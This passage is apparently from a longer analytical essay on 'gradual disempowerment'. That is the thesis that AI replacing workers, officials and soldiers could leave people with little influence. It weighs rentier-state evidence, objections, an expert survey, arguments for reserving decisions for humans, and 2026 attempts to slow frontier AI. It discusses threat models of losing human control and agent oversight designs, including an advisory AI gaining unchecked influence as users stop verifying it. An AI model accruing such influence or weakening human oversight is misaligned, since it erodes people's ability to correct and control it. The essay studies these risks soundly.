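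Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, but they think competition will put them at a disadvantage. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. This is a good reason to doubt that resistance would succeed everywhere, but a forecast should still account for it. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline look less likely. His alternative is also worrying, because he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

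### What oil states and Norway show

No state has yet replaced its people with AI, but Kulveit and colleagues use states that have lived largely on oil to show what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Political scientists call these *rentier states*, because their income resembles rent from land more than taxes on work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. It can also leave people untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics.

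Research gives this analogy some support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data from 1971 to 1997 on 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. They examined countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies.

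The evidence that oil helps existing autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. It also shows that citizens can be both prosperous and politically weak for a long time. Citizens of the United Arab Emirates have become rich, but the only national body they help elect cannot block a bill.

Norway had been a democracy for generations when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. The government saves its oil revenue in a fund and follows a rule that limits how much it spends each year. Established institutions can evidently survive a very large income that most citizens did nothing to produce.

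Norway is a weaker counterexample to gradual disempowerment than it may seem. Its economy still needs workers, its government still taxes them heavily, and its army still conscripts them. Oil reduced the state's need for one kind of revenue, whereas AI might also replace the workers, officials and soldiers. Even an autocrat with unlimited oil money has needed people to guard him, so oil states don't show what would happen if a ruler didn't need human guards.

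### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is "very far from convinced". In his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody chose the industrial revolution or the spread of English. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that people have some influence now and could end up with much less.

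Cowen mainly objects that the argument gives no good reason to expect AI systems to collude against people. He points out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He expects AI systems to be just as divided, and thinks American and Chinese ones are unlikely to cooperate. He thinks "checks and balances forever" is by far the more likely outcome.

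But gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. If ten rival freight companies each replace their dispatchers with AI to undercut the others, all the dispatchers lose their jobs without the companies ever cooperating. Rivalry protects the dispatchers only as long as some company does better by employing them. Checks and balances stop one party from dominating the rest, but they may do little to stop a change that every party has its own reason to make.

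Cowen's point about ownership is stronger. He notes how cheaply people were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek, and expects AI to be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership". If so, people could lose their wages and still have an income and a say in what the economy produces. But owning a copy of a model doesn't mean owning the computers that run it. A million people with free copies might still have to rent computing power from a few companies, and in Restrepo's economic model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. So whether Cowen is right depends heavily on who owns the data centres.

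### Whether being needed gave people influence

History also gives us reason to doubt that being needed gives people power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no vote and hardly any rights. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. The economy depends on their work, but they have no say in government. Conversely, pensioners in democracies do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote.

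Kulveit and colleagues could answer that being needed helps people only if they can organise and withhold what others need, which slaveholders used violence to prevent. They could also say that pensioners are a poor test, because workers expect to grow old themselves and would object if the state abandoned pensioners. In a society that needed nobody's work, no group would have leverage to use on another's behalf.

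Both answers are reasonable, but they complicate the argument. If people also need rights and organisations to gain influence, strong ones might preserve some of that influence after people's work stops mattering. The claim that votes alone would be too weak is still the argument's least supported step.

### Whether loyal AI advisers would protect people

Another objection is that people would also have AI to help them defend their interests. An AI adviser that understood politics better than any lobbyist could warn its user that a bill would weaken her rights, explain the bill and draft her complaint. Millions of such advisers might also help their users organise, which is hard when everyone is busy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

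A warning is not enough if each person still has reason to automate. A freight company owner's loyal AI adviser might warn her that automation will eventually leave people like her with less influence, but it would also have to tell her that her rivals are automating and that she will go bankrupt if she doesn't. If all ten owners followed advice that was good for each of them individually, they could bring about the result they wanted to avoid. They would need an enforceable agreement, which the advisers could help negotiate, but only if the owners and their governments were willing to be bound by it.

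The advisers might also gain power over their users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even an AI limited to giving advice gains power over events as its user gets out of the habit of questioning it. Suppose a woman checks 90 of every 100 answers when she first gets an adviser, but only 10 a year later. She now accepts 90 unchecked instead of 10, so a safety test that measured the adviser's influence at launch would be badly out of date. Sharma and colleagues warn that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, more of the economy's work may stop reflecting human values, even before AI works by itself.

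### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". The paper defines this risk as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, which could make people feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled".

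They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

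On average, the experts gave loss of human agency at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, whether organisations and governments carried on as usual or made pragmatic efforts. With pragmatic efforts, the chance was between 5 and 10 per cent, since only five other risks exceeded 10 per cent. Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity if organisations and governments carried on as usual, but the concentration of power among those who own or control AI was. The experts gave that risk an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, or 11 per cent with pragmatic efforts.

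We can learn little about gradual disempowerment from these figures. The definition covers both one person's loss of skill or confidence and a society's loss of control, so we can't tell which the experts had in mind. Much of what concerns Kulveit and colleagues may also have fallen under other headings, such as concentration of power, inequality and failures of governance. The question covered five years, but the process might take decades.

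The harm scale also fits the subject poorly. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a "global democratic collapse". A country whose people grew richer as their votes slowly stopped mattering would show no harm under most of the scale's ten headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find gradual social change harder to rate than a cyberattack.

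The panel's members may have been unusually worried, because they were specialists in the risks of AI and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel also drew about 79 per cent of its members from Europe or North America. Individual estimates can be much more pessimistic than the panel's. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He was estimating a different outcome over a longer period, so his figure doesn't directly conflict with the panel's.

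### What could confirm or refute the argument

Some steps of the argument are already open to observation, while others depend on a future that may never come.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Mixed: states have extended rights to win workers and soldiers, but have also exploited people they needed | Groups whose work nobody needs keep their influence for decades |
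| AI will replace people in most roles | AI writes most new code at some companies, but the roles of worker, soldier and official are still largely human | Labour's share of income holds steady long after AI can do most office work |
| Votes and purchases would be too weak by themselves | Indirect and disputed, mainly from oil states | A government that hardly taxes wages still loses elections and obeys the result |
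| One loss speeds up the others | Companies use their profits to influence laws and opinion | Voters and courts repeatedly take decisions back from AI despite lobbying |
| The loss would be permanent | None | People regain influence after losing much of it |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and other capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest recording how much popular culture people still create, how complex laws have become, and what share of major company decisions AI makes.

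Some of these signs would be hard to interpret. Laws were growing longer before AI could write them. A company could report that its directors made every major decision when they had only approved what software proposed. Labour's share of income is easier to measure, but it could fall because a few companies had become very profitable. It also would not show who controlled the rest of the income.

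Watching what happens when people try to change something would be more informative. If voters choose a party that promises to remove software from benefit decisions, researchers can check whether the government removes it, how long that takes and whether enough officials still know how to do the work. A society in which such attempts usually succeed has kept much of its influence, even if it delegates many decisions.

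The same test can also help show whether a loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and there is no realistic way to restore it. One failed attempt to take back a decision would not show that the loss was permanent, since a later attempt might succeed. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, especially if, with each attempt, fewer people were able to do the work and the government needed their cooperation less.

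## Reserving decisions for people

People whose work nobody needs could still keep some influence through laws or customs that require a person to make certain decisions, even if a machine would make them better. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind examines what might support such a rule. He imagines AI that does every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would remain for people. He finds that economic efficiency, people's preferences and morality each limit automation.

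### What efficiency and taste leave to people

Susskind explains the efficiency limit using the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should leave knitting to others, because each hour he spent on it would take an hour away from far more valuable football. Other knitters have a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they give up less by knitting.

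Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 legal opinions or 20 robot visits to elderly people at home, while a person can write one opinion or make two visits in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five opinions for each visit, while the person gives up only half an opinion. It is therefore efficient for the machine to write and the person to visit. The person may still earn very little. If an hour of computing costs $1, a robot's visit costs 5 cents, and customers who care only about the result will pay the person no more than 10 cents an hour. Susskind has shown in earlier models that wages can fall to zero as fewer tasks remain for people, though other economists, including Restrepo, reach more hopeful results.

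Work of this kind would give people no particular control, even if it paid well. In an efficient division of labor, people do the tasks that are relatively expensive to do by machine, and in this example the machine writes the legal opinions.

The preference limit arises because people care about how others do things as well as the results. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether people would still play the game. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner may add nothing, yet chess has become more popular. Susskind concludes that spectators value human achievement for its own sake. But a champion who plays worse than a computer harms nobody, unlike a doctor who misses a tumour.

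Susskind's examples of empathy are closer to important decisions. Someone who is dying may want another person to feel her distress, and a machine without feelings can't do that, however well it recognises her distress. This is a good reason to have a nurse at the bedside, but a weaker reason to have the nurse choose the dose.

### Whether people want a human to decide

Experiments suggest that many people prefer human deciders, but the preference depends on the task and on what they expect from the machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In a later study, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But in *Algorithm Appreciation*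 (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that, for tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, people relied more on advice if they thought it came from an algorithm.

People resist machines more when the decision is a moral one. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected even when the results were good. Limiting the machine to advice or stressing its expertise reduced the aversion somewhat, but it was hard to remove.

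In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI one. The gap narrowed when the AI court gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision. Part of the gap came from people's belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, and that part should shrink once people know that the machine is more accurate.

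Most of these participants judged imaginary cases before chatbots became common. People who now ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner may feel differently about a machine judge. Susskind expects tastes to change, and doubts that anyone would always prefer a human process no matter how much better the alternative became. A patient might choose a doctor who is right 88 times in 100 over a machine that is right 90 times, but few would do so if the machine were right 99 times. So people's preferences can help keep a decision reserved for humans for a while, but they won't do so reliably as machines improve.

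### Which decisions need a person

Susskind's moral limit concerns tasks that people *ought* to do themselves, whether or not anyone prefers it. He argues that its strength depends on whether the moral reason has anything to do with results. Suppose human judges pass the wrong sentence in 10 cases out of 100 and a machine does so in 5. Someone who still wants human judges accepts 5 more wrong sentences in every 100 cases. If she would change her mind when the judges were wrong 40 times and the machine once, her reasoning depends partly on results, and a good enough machine's results will eventually outweigh her other reasons. Only someone who would never change her mind has a reason that technical progress can't weaken, and Susskind expects AI to test even her view.

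Many familiar arguments for human control fail this test. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because its models were not reliable enough, which is a reason to wait for better models. Some scholars want a human to decide so that someone can explain the decision. But a doctor asked to justify a diagnosis may cite only instinct, and Susskind thinks AI could become better than people at explaining decisions.

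He lists other reasons that do not depend on results. One is that only people can exercise moral judgement, which a machine can merely imitate. Another is that only a person can be responsible. But responsibility alone does not require a person in each case, because a designer or minister could accept it in advance, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue. The philosopher John Tasioulas gives a reason that does. When one human being judges another, Tasioulas sees a solidarity between them because both can reason and act on reasons. A judge who signs a machine's sentence without considering the defendant would not provide this solidarity.

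One way to apply these reasons to a particular decision is to assume that the machine decided correctly and ask who could still complain. A patient with the right diagnosis has little to complain about, but a defendant with the right sentence could say that he was entitled to have another person hear him. If that entitlement is his alone, a court could let him waive it and choose the machine. In war, an army can't rely on consent because it can't ask the person facing death.

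Lawmaking is the clearest case of a decision that should be permanently reserved for people. Even if a machine made excellent laws, everyone bound by them could object to having had no part in making them, and no citizen could waive that objection for the others. There are also strong arguments for reserving sentencing and decisions to kill in war, but they rest on what one person owes another, which is more open to dispute than a people's right to govern itself.

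Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar line in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for advanced AI. In a reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he called handing over government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions than democracies. He distinguished government from specific tasks that AI could do more automatically, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

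The distinction between specific tasks and collective decisions is useful, but many decisions involve both. Amodei said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Estimating which patients in a crowded hospital will survive is a specific task. Whether to treat the youngest or the sickest first is a collective decision about whose life takes priority, and software that ranks the patients does both. A hospital could let software make the estimates while an elected body sets the order of priority.

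### Two countries, one slower than the other

A country that reserves decisions for people may grow more slowly than one that does not. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One reserves decisions for people and grows at 5 per cent a year, while the other hands more of them to AI and grows at 6 per cent. After 20 years, the slower economy is 2.65 times its original size and the faster one is 3.21 times. The table also shows the results for smaller and larger gaps in growth.

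| Rival's growth | Rival's size after 20 years | Rival's lead | Slower country's share of their joint output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.92 times | 10% | 48% |
| 6% | 3.21 times | 21% | 45% |
| 8% | 4.66 times | 76% | 36% |

The people of the slower country become much richer in every row of the table, so the pressure to stop reserving decisions for people comes from the rival's relative power, not from poverty. If the rival grows at 6 per cent, it can spend 21 per cent more on its army than the slower country while devoting the same share of its income to it. If the rival spends 3 per cent of its output on defence, the slower country must spend about 3.6 per cent of its own to match it. It can afford that, and might well pay it if it valued governing itself. If the rival grows at 8 per cent, the slower country must spend about 5.3 per cent, and the burden keeps rising.

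The example assumes that human decisions reduce growth by a full percentage point every year, but the loss depends on which decisions people keep. If human judges cost 0.3 per cent of national output and AI judges would cost nothing, keeping human judges makes the country 0.3 per cent poorer, and the gap doesn't widen. Reserving decisions about research and investment would cost more because those decisions affect growth itself, so each year's loss compounds.

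Competition therefore threatens human control of some decisions much more than others. A country can keep human judges almost indefinitely. It can probably keep a human parliament too, as long as slow legislation doesn't hold back whole industries. Human decisions in war are harder to keep, because an enemy that decides faster may win before the difference in growth matters. So limits on AI in weapons need agreement between rivals more than limits on AI in sentencing do.

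A law can remove the competitive pressure within one country by binding every competitor, as the European Union's oversight duties would. Without a law, a bank whose loan officers decide in person has to charge more than one that uses software, and it will survive only if enough customers are willing to pay more for that.

### Fewer decisions or better ones

The burden of reserving decisions for people also depends on how it is done. In January 2026 Singapore introduced a framework for AI agents that calls for human approval only at critical or irreversible steps. Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, reports that the framework confines agents to clear mandates and separate zones, while "watchdog" agents monitor their behaviour and raise an alarm if something looks wrong.

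Suppose an AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies takes 200 steps a day, and five of them, such as signing a contract, are hard to undo. If an official has 100 minutes a day to review the agent's work and must approve every step, she has 30 seconds for each. If she approves only the five that are hard to undo, she has 20 minutes for each. She is then much more likely to make a real decision, and the agent spends less time waiting for her.

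The design depends on who classifies the steps. A refusal of benefits can be reversed on appeal, so an office might leave it to the agent even though the claimant needs the benefits now. A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. A hospital could reassign any single scan from the AI to a radiologist, but if it trained no radiologists for ten years, nobody there could take over the work. A careful version of Singapore's rule would count losing the ability to reverse a decision as an irreversible step.

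Ludwig and colleagues have proposed AI that helps people make good choices but leaves the choosing to them. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary of the proposal, the software helps people reach their own *reflective equilibrium*. The philosopher John Rawls used this term for the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together after she has revised each in light of the other.

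The software has five functions. For a woman choosing a pension, it could diagnose where her past choices went against her aims, translate the options into terms she cares about, search for suitable plans, show where each might lead, and help her carry out her decision. It is meant to hold her to aims she endorses herself, which Agrawal and colleagues call "first-person" paternalism, rather than to those of a government or a pension company, which they call "third-person" paternalism.

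But the software has to interpret what she endorses. If she says she wants to retire at 60 but spends everything she earns, she may lack self-control, or she may have decided she would rather enjoy her money now. If the designers assumed the first explanation, they would be imposing their own view of a good life. The software should show her the conflict and let her resolve it. A company that earned more from one plan than another would have a reason to make that choice for her.

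Singapore's approach reduces the number of decisions that people make, while Ludwig and colleagues try to improve the decisions people still make. An official considering five irreversible steps could benefit from both. If the two together halved the growth lost to human decisions in the example of the two countries, the slower country would grow at 5.5 per cent instead of 5, and its rival's lead after 20 years would be 10 per cent instead of 21.

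### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

People could also reserve for themselves the decision of how fast to build AI, and events in 2026 tested whether they could make it together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies close to automating AI research might soon improve their systems faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, rather than asking anyone to slow down immediately.

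Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress. He wanted outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety. The delay would also give the public more time to deliberate.

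The US government instead chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. It asked companies to adopt internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four measures limits the pace of development, and Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

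Since October the companies have set themselves some limits. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that the industry must slow down. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. It also adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei proposed a law with a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

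| Measure | What it slows | Who can abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing directly | Each company |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of one model, by at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, for 60 to 90 days, and any model that regulators block | Congress |

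The voluntary measures are small compared with the acceleration in AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed for 46 weeks and stopped entirely for six would still make as much progress in that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic's delay affects the training of one model, so the company has not stopped entirely. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

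OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The company argues that even a perfectly obedient system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Few voters could say how low perplexity should be allowed to go, so they would have to rely on experts to translate the limit into terms they could debate.

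Both companies want rules that bind their rivals too, and their own conduct shows why. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's racing to stay in front encourages others to race. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its restraint. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

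American rules would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the Americans might keep much of their lead. The same could happen in the example of the two countries if the faster one relied on the slower one's discoveries.

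How much this helps depends on how long the safety work takes. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, the United States might gain a useful part of that time by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

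Collective decision-making about AI has gone badly so far this year. According to 80,000 Hours, two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and many of the people building it agree. Yet no legislature has voted to slow it, and companies can drop the existing limits whenever they want. Amodei's proposed law would change that by letting regulators block dangerous models and preventing AI from building its own successor without people. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, so a new Congress may have to decide whether to adopt a similar law.
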